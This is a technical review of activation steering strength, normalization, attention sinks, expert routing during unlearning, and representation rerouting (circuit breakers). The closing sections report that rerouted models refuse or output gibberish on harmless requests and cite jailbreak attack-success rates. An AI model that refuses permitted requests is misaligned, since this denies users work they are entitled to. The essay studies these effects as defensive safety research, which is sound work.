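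Wu and colleagues conclude that the apparent growth depended on the raw units, the readout and the fixed operating point together, because correcting any one of them removed it. Their evidence about units is weaker than that conclusion suggests. When they kept the new readout but returned to raw units and a fixed operating point, the slope was 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62 that only just includes zero. When they also corrected the units and the operating point, the slope was 0.31 again, with a much wider interval because they used fewer prompts. So the new readout was enough to make the trend statistically insignificant, and normalizing the strength didn't flatten it further. The doses were uneven, but this test doesn't show that they caused the trend.

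The test also has little statistical power. It covers five models from one family, and Alibaba trained each model separately, so they may differ in more than size. Wu and colleagues estimate that they would need three to four times as many concepts or models to rule out a slope of 0.3. They tested the models above 14B with fewer settings and at reduced precision, so those results can't extend the trend line, although steering still had a clear effect on all of these models.

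### Why stronger steering stops working

Even when strength is measured in comparable units, stronger steering doesn't always work better. In the same study, the effect rose with relative strength, peaked at a different strength in each model, and then fell. The generated text changed in a similar way. At a relative strength of 0.2, the Paris direction made Llama-3.1-8B mention the Eiffel Tower in a fluent story about a woman drinking her morning coffee, but at 0.35 the model just repeated "Parisian".

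*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains this pattern with a simplified language model. The model has one vector h for each context and multiplies h by a matrix to get the logits. The paper assumes the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector v is the average h for contexts that express a concept minus the average for contexts that don't.

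Adding αv then raises each token's logit by αM, plus a constant shared by all tokens. M is the token's log-odds score, which measures on a logarithmic scale how much more likely the token is after contexts with the concept than after those without it. A token with original probability p gets a new probability proportional to p × e^(αM).

Suppose there are only three tokens: "the" with M = 0, "city" with M = 2, and "Paris" with M = 3.

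| Token | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 90% | 51% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| "city" | 9% | 38% | 50% | 14% |
| "Paris" | 1% | 11% | 41% | 86% |

As steering gets stronger, a token becomes more likely only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises as probability shifts towards tokens with a high M. "The" is below the average from the start, "city" falls below it just before α = 2, and "Paris" always stays above it. Moderate steering therefore gives a mixture of related words, while strong steering leaves almost nothing except the word with the highest M and removes the ordinary words that sentences need.

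Taimeskhanov and colleagues also calculate how much steering harms predictions on ordinary text. For small α, the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy) rises by about ½ × Var(M) × α², where Var(M) is the variance of M over the tokens the model would normally produce. Under this formula, steering always does some damage, but weak steering does very little, and doubling a small α quadruples the damage. Equal relative strengths may do unequal harm because the damage depends on how the vector affects the scores of different tokens, which its length alone doesn't determine.

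In a real transformer, normalization limits the damage. At very large α, v is much larger than h, so the logits approach those v would produce alone. The output then no longer depends on the prompt, and the error levels off.

The researchers tested these predictions on eleven language models. As α increased, the probabilities of most tracked tokens rose and then fell, a few kept rising, and the error grew and levelled off as predicted. The share of texts expressing the concept mostly followed the predicted S-shaped rise, but in some cases it dropped again because punctuation marks became the most likely tokens. The simplified model doesn't predict that drop, because in that model the concept's total probability can only rise with α.

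### Choosing a fair operating point

A comparison between families is fairer if researchers choose the layer and strength separately for each model, using examples that don't count towards its final score. If they pick the best of many settings on the test examples, part of the apparent success will be luck.

The choice of strength must also account for text quality. Wu and colleagues tested relative strengths between 0.25 and 4 and picked the setting with the largest effect on log-probabilities. Llama's story had already degenerated at 0.35, so some of the settings they picked for Qwen3 may well produce unreadable text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then searching below it for the setting that best expresses the concept within a fixed limit on quality loss. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses a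 similar rule for emotions and personality traits, counting only strengths at which fluency and relevance to the prompt both score above 85 out of 100.

### What normalization leaves unexplained

When researchers use relative strength, the best settings for different families look much more alike. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 50 concepts, scaling the steering vector to each token's norm. With the paper's new method, the selected relative strengths average 0.60 for Llama, 0.62 for Qwen3 and 0.69 for Gemma. With ordinary difference-of-means steering, they average 0.46, 0.62 and 0.66. The best strength varies more between concepts than between families. In Llama, for example, it ranges from 0 to 0.9 with the new method. The averages may look closer than they should because the search stopped at a relative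 strength of 1.

Even within one model, the same relative strength doesn't always have the same effect. Llama-3.1-8B typically worked well at about 0.6 in that study, but it broke down at 0.35 with the Paris direction. The two cases used different directions and different layers, one about halfway through the model and the other about 80% of the way through. Two vectors of the same relative strength can also differ in how far they turn the activation and how much they lengthen it, which *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* treats as separate controls.

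Using one average norm for a whole layer introduces an error that is small next to the tenfold gaps between models, though it could be larger in Gemma, whose norms vary more. But *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of the norms in Gemma-2-2B was at most 13% of the layer's mean, about the same as in Llama-3.1-8B.

Steering results still differ between models when each gets a suitable strength, but how much they differ depends on the target. With difference-of-means steering and the quality threshold of 85, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma scored 75, 77 and 77 out of 100 for personality traits, but 59, 62 and 79 for emotions. Klerings and colleagues also tuned the layer and strength for each model. When they asked for a random sentence, they could set its tense without breaking the text in 94% of cases for Llama and 96% for Qwen,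 and its aspect in 66% and 51%. These rates don't capture changes of topic. In one example, steering Llama towards the present tense changed its output from a sunset over the ocean to a self-description by a 25-year-old vegetarian.

In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the effect was 7.0 for Ministral-8B, 11.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, 13.2 for Qwen3-8B and 21.0 for Gemma-2-9B. The models ranked differently by pass rate, with Ministral and Gemma both at 96%, Llama at 83% and Qwen3 at 79%. Qwen3 was a base model and the others were instruction-tuned, so post-training could explain part of the gap. The effect also ranged from 6.9 to 17.2 among Qwen3 models, so most of the differences between families are no larger than the differences within one family.

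Gemma 2 is the most consistent exception. It had the highest emotion scores and the largest effect among these 8B to 9B models. Its 27B version reached 22.9, while the other four models of 24B or more stayed between 4.5 and 7.1. Siu and colleagues could hardly reduce hallucination in the 2B version, so Gemma doesn't respond more strongly to everything. But units alone don't explain its strong response to concepts and emotions, and neither study isolates the cause.

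## Which architectural features change the damage?

Gemma 2 still stood out when researchers matched steering strength between models, and its unusual normalization may be the reason. Three other features may also affect the damage: tokens with enormous activations, feed-forward blocks divided into "experts" that switch on and off, and the state-space layers that replace attention in models such as Mamba. Da Silva and colleagues searched for patterns in other features, such as depth and vocabulary size, and found none. For expert routing, researchers have changed the suspected cause by itself in a large model, and much of the damage disappeared. For normalization, enormous activations and state-space layers, the evidence is limited to correlations or reasoning about how the layers work.

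### Where a model normalizes

In Llama and Qwen, each block normalizes its input and adds its output to the residual stream as it is. If x is the stream, N the normalization and F the attention or feed-forward block, the stream becomes

x + F(N(x))

Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, write the feed-forward step this way in their analysis of model editing. Gemma 2 normalizes the output too, before adding it:

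x + N₂(F(N₁(x)))

Many papers call this design "post-norm", though the original post-norm transformers normalized the whole sum x + F(x), which Gemma 2 doesn't do.

The second normalization roughly fixes the length of the vector a block writes. RMSNorm scales a vector with d entries to length √d, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. With 3,600 entries and gains of 1, every block writes a vector of length 60, whatever its input. If steering adds a vector of length 300, later blocks can cancel it only if at least five of them write vectors pointing directly against it, which leaves those blocks no output for their ordinary work. A Llama block can write vectors of different lengths, so a single block could in principle cancel the whole addition. Its output length is also limited, because its input always has about the same length and its weights are fixed, but the limit is looser.

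This suggests that Gemma 2 should be worse at correcting a disturbance. But the same limit could protect it by preventing a block from writing a long, damaging vector in response to a strange input, as a Llama block can. Which effect is larger depends on the learned gains and on how the blocks respond to strange inputs. A researcher could test this by training two small models that differ only in the second normalization and steering both. Without a test like that, the link between normalization placement and collateral harm is a conjecture.

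Georgii Aparin and Tatiana Gaintseva provide some correlational evidence in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They measured how much activation norms vary three quarters of the way through the layers of seven models, using ten collections of text. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
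|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% | 365.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 149.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 13.7% | 220.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |

At the last prompt token, Gemma's activation norms vary about six times as much as those of any other model. An activation whose norm is one standard deviation below Gemma's mean is about a third as long as one whose norm is one standard deviation above it. An intervention with a fixed coefficient is therefore about three times as strong, relative to the activation, on some prompts as on others.

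Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that Gemma's second normalization causes the variation, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. At generated tokens, where most steering is applied, Gemma is only modestly more variable than the other tuned models. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B is far more variable than Gemma at these tokens, although it has the same architecture as its tuned version. Gemma's figure also depends heavily on the text, ranging from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers.

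On TruthfulQA questions, Aparin and Gaintseva found a variation of 51% in Gemma-2-9B-it and between 5% and 9% in the six Llama and Qwen models. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* reports similarly low figures, from 2.5% to 7.3%, for four models on the same benchmark. Gemma-2-9B-it therefore looks unusual, but neither comparison shows which of its features is responsible. The second normalization could contribute, but so could post-training or the prompt format.

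The concepts that researchers steer seem to be encoded in the direction of the activations rather than in their variable norms. Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations. In Gemma, a classifier given only the norm scored between 47% and 52%, about as well as guessing. One given only the direction did nearly as well as one given the whole activation, for instance 71.0% against 71.6% on short film reviews. The other six models gave the same result.

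### What the length of an activation does

To find out, Aparin and Gaintseva controlled angle and length separately. Let r be an activation's norm, s the steering direction (with length 1), and v the direction of everything in the activation that lies at right angles to s. Their method replaces the activation with

βr(γs + √(1 − γ²)v)

Here γ is the cosine between the new activation and the steering direction, so it sets the angle. β sets the norm, which stays the same when β = 1.

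Keeping the norm fixed at r during steering usually shrinks the part of the activation that isn't along s, which includes the grammar, the topic and the user's question. At γ = 0.7, the part along s has length 0.7r, so by Pythagoras the rest has length √(1 − 0.49)r, or 0.71r. Most activations start nearly at right angles to any given direction, so the rest had a length of almost r before steering and shrinks to about 71% of it. If the norm rises by 20% at the same γ, the rest shrinks only to 86%.

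The researchers steered all seven models towards truthful, positive or non-toxic text. They steered at every token and reported each model's perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia passages as a multiple of its perplexity without steering. The gain is the average improvement in the target behaviour, in percentage points.

| Target cosine γ | Perplexity, same norm | Perplexity, norm +20% | Gain, same norm | Gain, norm +20% |
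|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At γ = 0.7, the longer activation cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and it had the lowest perplexity of the four lengths tried in all 70 test splits. Only the length changed, so this is causal evidence. But the length matters most at strengths too high to use. At γ = 0.7, perplexity was still 83 times the original, which means the text was ruined, and the target behaviour improved less than at γ = 0.3.

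Aparin and Gaintseva propose that the norm of a token's vector determines how much information it can represent. On their account, a strong concept crowds out other information in a vector of fixed length, while a longer vector has room for both. But the next block normalizes its input, which removes any pure change of length. The normalized vector is the same whether β is 1 or 1.2, and the concept takes up the same share of it.

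The arithmetic shows what does change. Because N(βx) = N(x), the next block writes the same output either way, and the stream becomes

βx + F(N(x)) = β(x + F(N(x))/β)

The same step repeats at every later layer, and the last normalization, just before the unembedding matrix, removes the factor β. So making every token's activation 20% longer has the same effect as keeping its length and shrinking everything later blocks add to 1/1.2, or 83%, of its size. This holds for Gemma 2 as well as for Llama and Qwen, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that normalization adds to avoid dividing by zero.

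The capacity explanation is therefore wrong in its literal form, but a related one may still hold. The final output depends on the balance between what the stream already holds and what later blocks add to it. Preserving the norm at γ = 0.7 shrinks the existing context to 71% while later blocks still add outputs of full size, and an activation with a larger norm corrects some of this imbalance. Alternatively, later blocks may respond badly to a steered input, so that anything that reduces their output helps.

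These two explanations predict different best lengths. If the problem is imbalance, the best β is the one that restores the context to its original length, which is 1.40 at γ = 0.7 and 1.05 at γ = 0.3. At γ = 0.3, β = 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in 40 of the 70 splits, β = 1.1 in 15 and β = 1 in 10. This favours the explanation that turning down later blocks helps in itself, though the average perplexities at γ = 0.3 were almost identical. At γ = 0.7, perplexity was still falling at β = 1.2, the largest value tested, so the best length is unknown.

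The damage clearly also depends on what happens to the rest of the activation. In another test, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the norm and the target cosine fixed and rotated the remaining part by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by about a further 22%. It generally rose more when they rotated that part along directions in which activations normally vary a lot than when they rotated it in a random direction.

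One comparison doesn't fit the idea that an activation's norm controls fluency. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token, and shrinking each activation back to its old norm afterward hardly changed the results. Rotating every token by the same angle also preserves the norm, but it raised perplexity much more at high strength. The two methods reached the same average cosine but differed in which tokens they turned most, and one kind of token may be responsible for the gap in perplexity.

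None of this explains why families differ. Aparin and Gaintseva report the effect of length only for the seven models together and for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In that model, a longer activation reduced perplexity at γ = 0.7 from 453 times the original to 282 times. Strong rotation did more harm there than in the seven-model average, but the longer activation reduced the harm by a similar factor in both.

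### Attention sinks

The weights in an attention head come from a softmax, so they must add up to 1. Even when no token is relevant to the head, the weight has to go somewhere, and in many models most of it goes to the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Its residual stream often contains massive activations, which are a few entries far larger than the rest. They make the norm very large, and the token then works more like a fixed marker than a word.

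When Aparin and Gaintseva measured norms across every prompt token instead of only the last, the variation rose from 7% to 479% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 8% to 140% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (last column of the norm table). They trace most of this increase to the first few positions, where both families have tokens with unusual norms. If only the first token in a 100-token prompt had a different norm, that norm would have to be about 94 times as large as the others to produce the Qwen figure, and about 17 times as large to produce the Llama figure. Sinks add the least variation in Gemma, the family whose norms were least stable at the last prompt token. Its variation rose from 53% to 100%, the lowest all-token figure of the seven models.

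Differences within families are also large. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has a figure of 365%, more than twice that of either of the two larger tuned Llamas, so describing Llama's sinks as moderate and Qwen's as large would be a poor summary.

A steering method's effect on a sink depends on how the method sets its strength. Suppose a method adds a vector that is half as long as an ordinary activation and at right angles to the activation it is added to. This turns an ordinary token's activation by 27 degrees, but turns a sink's activation, if it is 94 times as long, by only 0.3 degrees. A method that rotates every token's activation to the same cosine with the steering direction turns the sink as far as the rest. Later heads may then fail to detect the sink and spread their attention over tokens irrelevant to their task.

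This could explain why rotating every token by the same angle did so much more harm than adding a vector and restoring the norm. The rotation changes the sink, while the addition barely affects it. But Aparin and Gaintseva steered all tokens together, so their results can't separate the sink's contribution from that of other tokens. Differences in sink size have been measured, but their role in collateral harm is still a conjecture. Repeating the rotation while leaving the first token unrotated would settle the question.

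Sinks can also distort the measurement of relative strength. In the imaginary 100-token prompts, the activation norm averaged over all tokens is 1.93 times the norm of an ordinary token in the Qwen-like case and 1.16 times in the Llama-like case. A nominal relative strength of 0.5 based on that average would be 0.96 for ordinary Qwen tokens and 0.58 for ordinary Llama tokens, so Qwen would look more fragile than it is. Measuring the norm at the last prompt token avoids this. Steering only from that token onwards, as *Conditional Optimal Bridge* does, also avoids altering the sink.

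### Models that choose between experts

Normalization and sinks affect how far a disturbance spreads. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a disturbance can also change which weights the model uses. Each feed-forward block consists of many smaller networks called experts. A router scores each expert by taking the dot product of that expert's vector and the token's hidden state. The block runs only the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by a softmax of the scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, runs 8 of 128 experts in each layer, so each token uses about 3 billion of the model's 30 billion parameters. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov et al., 2026) lists GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 among the leading models with this design. Most research on steering and unlearning has used dense models, in which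 every token uses all the weights.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small change to the hidden state can have a large effect. Suppose a router runs the two highest-scoring experts, and the top three scores are 2.00, 1.51 and 1.50. The first expert supplies 62% of the output and the second 38%. If steering lowers the second score by 0.02, the third expert replaces the second and supplies more than a third of the output. In a dense block, a change that small would alter the output only slightly.

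Gu and colleagues work out that, to a first approximation, a change to the residual stream affects a router's choice only through the part that lies in the space spanned by the router's vectors. With 128 experts and a 2,048-dimensional stream, that space covers at most a sixteenth of the dimensions, so most of a random change lies outside it. But each layer's router has its own 128 vectors, and if they all point in independent directions, sixteen layers are enough to cover the whole stream. A steering vector that stays in the stream for the rest of the model is therefore almost certain to affect some of the routers.

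*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) shows that a single expert can have a large effect on a model's output. The experiments used very small language models, with 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 experts in each layer, of which four run at a time. Blocking one expert that specialized in place names cut the probability of geographic words by 23% on relevant prompts. Blocking an expert for words about time cut the probability of those words by 34%, while blocking a random expert made no difference. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connecting words also had almost no effect, because the router rarely activated them on the test prompts. Each expert in these models reads and writes along a single direction, so it is much simpler than an expert in a large model.

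Most evidence from larger models comes from unlearning studies. In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used four unlearning methods to remove hazardous knowledge from two MoE models, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They then repeated each run with their own addition, SEUF. The table gives MMLU accuracy.

| Unlearning method | Qwen1.5-MoE | Qwen1.5-MoE with SEUF | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | DeepSeek-V2-Lite with SEUF |
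|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | – | 55.5% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 33.9% | 50.1% | 31.5% | 51.0% |
| Gradient difference | 29.7% | 53.0% | 39.3% | 49.0% |
| NPO | 46.1% | 54.7% | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 35.6% | 53.5% | 45.4% | 54.2% |

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Without SEUF, the models lost between 8 and 30 points. Two dense models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, generally lost less, but that comparison is only correlational because the dense models come from other families with different training.

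Zhuang and colleagues then tracked which experts the models used. As unlearning went on, the routers gradually stopped choosing the experts that had handled the forget set. This happened even when the researchers froze the routers, because training the experts in one layer changed the input to the next layer's router. Sending a virology question to an expert without virology knowledge improves the training objective, even if the original expert still has that knowledge.

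SEUF is designed to prevent this. It finds the one expert that the router favours most on the forget set, trains only that expert and its router, and adds a penalty that keeps the expert in use. Accuracy improved in all eight cases, but this may not be due to stabler routing alone, because SEUF also restricts training to 0.06% of the parameters, which should limit damage in any model. Training few parameters isn't enough by itself. Gradient ascent with LoRA, which trained about 0.9% of Qwen's parameters in small add-on matrices, left MMLU at 27%. The location of the trained parameters also matters a lot. With gradient ascent on DeepSeek, MMLU was 51% after training the top expert, 47% after training the top six in one layer, and 29% after training just three in different layers.

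*GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the router's effect. It measures routing stability by taking the number of experts chosen for retained material both before and after unlearning, and dividing it by the number chosen at either time, so 1 means no change. The table shows the paper's results for RMU, mainly from tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Treatment of the router | Accuracy on hazardous questions | Accuracy on retained material | Routing stability |
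|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 26% | 35% | 0.43 |
| Weights frozen | 26% | 32% | 0.57 |
| Constrained during training | 24% | 65% | 0.96 |
| Corrected after training | 28% | 66% | 0.99 |

With eight experts per token, a stability of 0.43 means that about five of the eight stayed the same, and 0.96 means that nearly all did. Freezing the router's weights helped little because the hidden states kept changing, the same reason Zhuang and colleagues had found.

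The last row is the most informative. The researchers ran RMU without any restriction, then adjusted the routers so that retained material got its original routing scores back. The unlearned experts kept the weights that RMU had given them. Accuracy still rose from 35% to 66%, and little of the hazardous knowledge returned. This is good evidence that misrouting caused much of the loss. It also counts against the explanation by Zhuang and colleagues, who blamed the loss mainly on excessive training of irrelevant experts. If those experts had been ruined, correcting the routing could not have restored so much accuracy.

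Unstable routing doesn't explain all of the damage, though. Unrestricted unlearning with RMU and NPO left routing about equally unstable (stability scores of 0.43 and 0.45), but retained accuracy was 35% with RMU and 48% with NPO. When Zhu and colleagues corrected the routers after unlearning with gradient difference, stability reached 0.99 but accuracy only 55%, so that method had also done damage that rerouting the tokens could not repair. In broader tests, their constrained models kept 86–90% of their original MMLU accuracy, compared with 66% for unrestricted ones. The constraint also made the forgetting more robust, as an adversarial test recovered 3% of the forgotten answers, compared with 11% after ordinary unlearning.

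*Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem, which could arise even if the routers did not change. An expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends to it. Suppose an expert runs on 40% of the forget set's tokens but only 2% of the retain set's. It is then trained to forget twenty times as often as it is trained to preserve its behavior. Giving the retain set twenty times the weight would correct this imbalance, but would also restrict changes to experts that already had enough protection.

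TRACE trains only the experts that the forget set uses unusually often, and gives extra weight to retained tokens that pass through them. In Qwen1.5-MoE, gradient difference by itself cut MMLU accuracy from 59.5% to 23.0%, about the level of random guessing. Training only the selected experts raised it to 57.3%, and adding the extra weights raised it to 58.2%. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 37.2% with gradient difference, but was 53.4% with the selected experts and 55.4% with the weights as well. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from training fewer experts. The extra weights, which address the imbalance that motivates the paper, added one or two percentage points.

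The choice of retain set mattered as much as the architecture. Xie and colleagues first used general Wikipedia text. When they replaced it with harmless biology and computer security texts, which activate more of the same experts as the forget set, plain gradient difference did about as well as TRACE. The same MoE model may therefore be fragile or fairly robust depending on the retain set.

The damage also depends on the settings used. Zhuang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both applied NPO to the same chat version of Qwen1.5-MoE. MMLU accuracy was 46% in the first study and 25% in the second, so neither figure alone shows how fragile the model is. The second run also removed more knowledge, lowering accuracy on hazardous computer security questions to 27%, compared with 34% in the first.

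A change of experts isn't always harmful. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the routes that four MoE models chose with other routes using the same number of experts. The routers chose well for tokens that the models predicted confidently, but they consistently missed better routes for the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning. Retraining only the last router changed the scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics competitions. A change in routing is therefore a useful warning sign, but researchers still have to test what the model can do.

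The evidence that stable routing matters is weaker for model editing. MoEEdit restricts each change to an expert's weights so that the expert's output, and therefore the next router's input, stays the same on a sample of material to preserve. Gu and colleagues report that this keeps routing stable and leaves unrelated facts mostly unchanged. But Maksimov and colleagues edit experts without that restriction and report accuracy on unrelated facts comparable to strong existing methods, at up to six times the speed. Edits may change hidden states too little for routing to matter much, since an edit makes a small change to a few layers, while unlearning may update every expert for many steps.

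None of these studies added a steering vector to the residual stream of a large MoE model. Their results suggest that steering would also change which experts the routers select, and that an MoE model might suddenly lose fluency at a steering strength where a similar dense model would decline gradually. This conjecture would be easy to test by recording the routers' selections while increasing the strength.

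### State-space models

A state-space layer, such as those in Mamba, has no attention and instead keeps a fixed-size set of numbers called the state. At each token, it lets part of the old state fade and mixes in information from the new token. The layer still reads from a residual stream and adds to it, so the basic steering method needs no change, and researchers can also edit the matrices that write to the stream. However, damage from an intervention may build up differently over a long text.

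If steering starts after the prompt, a transformer can still attend to the prompt in its original form. A pure state-space model keeps the prompt only in its state, which every steered token changes. Suppose the state keeps 90% of its content at each step and steering adds 1 unit every time. The accumulated steering goes from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71 and levels off at 10. Content that also adds 1 unit per step, but varies randomly from token to token, partly cancels out and levels off at a typical size of 2.3. The accumulated steering is then more than four times as large as the accumulated random content.

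A transformer can show a similar build-up when a head averages over many steered tokens, but the head can also concentrate on a few unsteered ones, which could limit the build-up. Mamba uses the current token to compute how fast its state fades, so it could make the state fade faster, though steering might disturb that calculation too. All of this is conjecture, but it could be tested by training a transformer and a state-space model on the same data, steering both at the same relative strength after an unsteered prompt, and measuring their fluency as the text grows. If harm builds up in the state, the gap in fluency between the two models should widen over the first few dozen tokens.

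## Why does rerouting preserve ability in some models and cause over-refusal or gibberish in others?

Rerouted versions of the same model can behave very differently. After Zou and colleagues applied representation rerouting (RR) to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model refused 6% of ordinary harmless requests. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) rerouted the same model with different data and settings, and it produced gibberish for 77% of the harmless requests in another test. That test was harder because its requests sound dangerous, but such a wide gap within one model still means that the model family is at most part of the explanation.

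### How rerouting trains a model

Rerouting needs two sets of examples. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a model that doesn't refuse. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, plus harmless requests from XSTest that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

Zou and colleagues keep one frozen copy of the model and, in a second copy, train only low-rank adapters, each of which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. They chose adapters because these made training more stable and better preserved the model's ordinary behaviour.

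Both copies then process the same text. If h is the hidden state in the frozen copy and h′ the state in the trained one, there are two losses to minimize:

- **Rerouting loss**, on the harmful examples: max(0, cos(h, h′))
- **Retain loss**, on the retained examples: ‖h − h′‖

The rerouting loss is 1 when the two states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Taking the maximum with 0 (the ReLU function) means that turning the state any further brings no benefit. The retain loss is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the states. The total is

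α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

where t is the current step and T the number of steps. At first, nearly all the weight is on rerouting. Halfway through, rerouting has three times the weight of the retain loss, and at the last step the two are equal. Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps and compared the hidden states at layers 10 and 20.

The rerouting loss doesn't specify where a harmful state should go. A stream with 4,096 dimensions has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to the original state, and few of them are likely to produce sensible text. Gibberish is therefore an acceptable result when the answer would have been harmful, and it becomes collateral harm only when a harmless request triggers it. In some tests, the model began a harmful answer and then broke off into meaningless text.

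Zou and colleagues also considered pushing harmful states towards a fixed random vector with a large norm, as RMU does, but the vector's length needed extensive tuning. In their comparison of losses, the results varied by model. On Mistral-7B, training towards a random target cut average attack success to 2.8%, against 7.0% for RR, but the model scored lower on MT-Bench (7.1 against 7.5), where a judge model rates answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10. On Llama-3-8B, training towards a constant random vector failed to converge.

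### Activation norms may shift the balance

Dropping the random target removed one length that researchers had to tune, but the retain loss still grows in proportion to the length of the hidden states. The rerouting loss uses a cosine, which ignores that length, so the same loss weights could balance the two losses differently in another model. This is an inference from the formulas, not a measured effect.

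Suppose a change to the adapters would lower the rerouting loss by 0.2 but shift the retained states by 1% of their length. If the activation norm is 10, the shift adds 0.1 to the retention loss, so at equal weights the change reduces the total loss. If the norm is 100, the shift adds 1, and the change increases the total loss. With the larger norm, the change would reduce the total loss only during the first third of the run, while the rerouting loss has more than five times the weight of the retention loss. The model with longer activations should therefore keep more of its ordinary behaviour, but also more of its harmful behaviour.

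Adjusting α can't correct this, because α multiplies both losses. Zou and colleagues set α to 5 for Mistral and 10 for Llama-3, which changes the size of the total loss but not the balance between the two losses. Dividing the retain loss by ‖h‖ would remove its dependence on the norm.

Rerouting also doesn't constrain the length, or norm, of the harmful states. Zou and colleagues found that their norms often rose dramatically, even though this lowers neither loss. Later layers change the direction of a very long vector less, so the growth may help keep the text incoherent once rerouting begins.

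### The original results

Zou and colleagues reported these results in 2024:

| Measure | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with RR | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 65.4% | 65.4% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| Average attack success | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

The second row averages six benchmarks, including MMLU. The third averages ten test conditions, one of which involves no attack. The last row comes from 500 real chatbot requests, with garbled answers counted as refusals for the rerouted models. Both models kept nearly all of their measured ability, but refusals almost tripled in Llama-3.

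Llama-3 needed a different retain set from Mistral because its post-training had already taught it to refuse most harmful requests, while Mistral had little refusal training to preserve. The rerouting loss covers the text of the request as well as the answer, so it can disturb the hidden states that lead to a polite refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore added examples of refusals to Llama-3's retain set. When they left these out, average attack success over six attacks fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, but the model's general ability also declined.

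Rerouting worked well on both Mistral and Llama, but the two models received somewhat different treatments. The results therefore don't show that the procedure used on Mistral would work unchanged on Llama.

### A published model that scored too well

Zou and colleagues also published the weights of their rerouted Llama-3. Wertheizer and colleagues ran this model on MT-Bench, where it scored 7.20, compared with 6.44 for the unmodified model. Safety training rarely improves general conversation, so they rerouted Llama-3 themselves. Their version scored 0.18 below its baseline.

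In 120 of 160 answers, the published model continued past the natural end and wrote extra assistant turns. The original model and the retrained version never did this. A chat model normally ends its turn with a special marker, but the published model's tokenizer settings specified the marker that ends a whole text instead.

The judge, another copy of Llama-3, seems to have rewarded extra length as if it were thoroughness. On one coding question, it gave the original model 5 points and the published model 9, though both wrote the same program. The inflated score may depend on the judge. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 as the judge and scored the published model at 7.72, slightly below the original's 7.84.

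Wertheizer and colleagues used different training data and rerouted layers 18 to 30 instead of layers 10 and 20, so their version isn't an exact replication. But the runaway answers are direct evidence that the higher score didn't come from greater ability.

### Harmless requests close to harmful ones

*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu et al., 2025) traces over-refusal to the position of the hidden states. A question about how methamphetamine damages the body is harmless, but its hidden state lies close to those of harmful questions about the drug. Rerouting doesn't precisely separate the harmless state from the harmful ones, so training moves it too.

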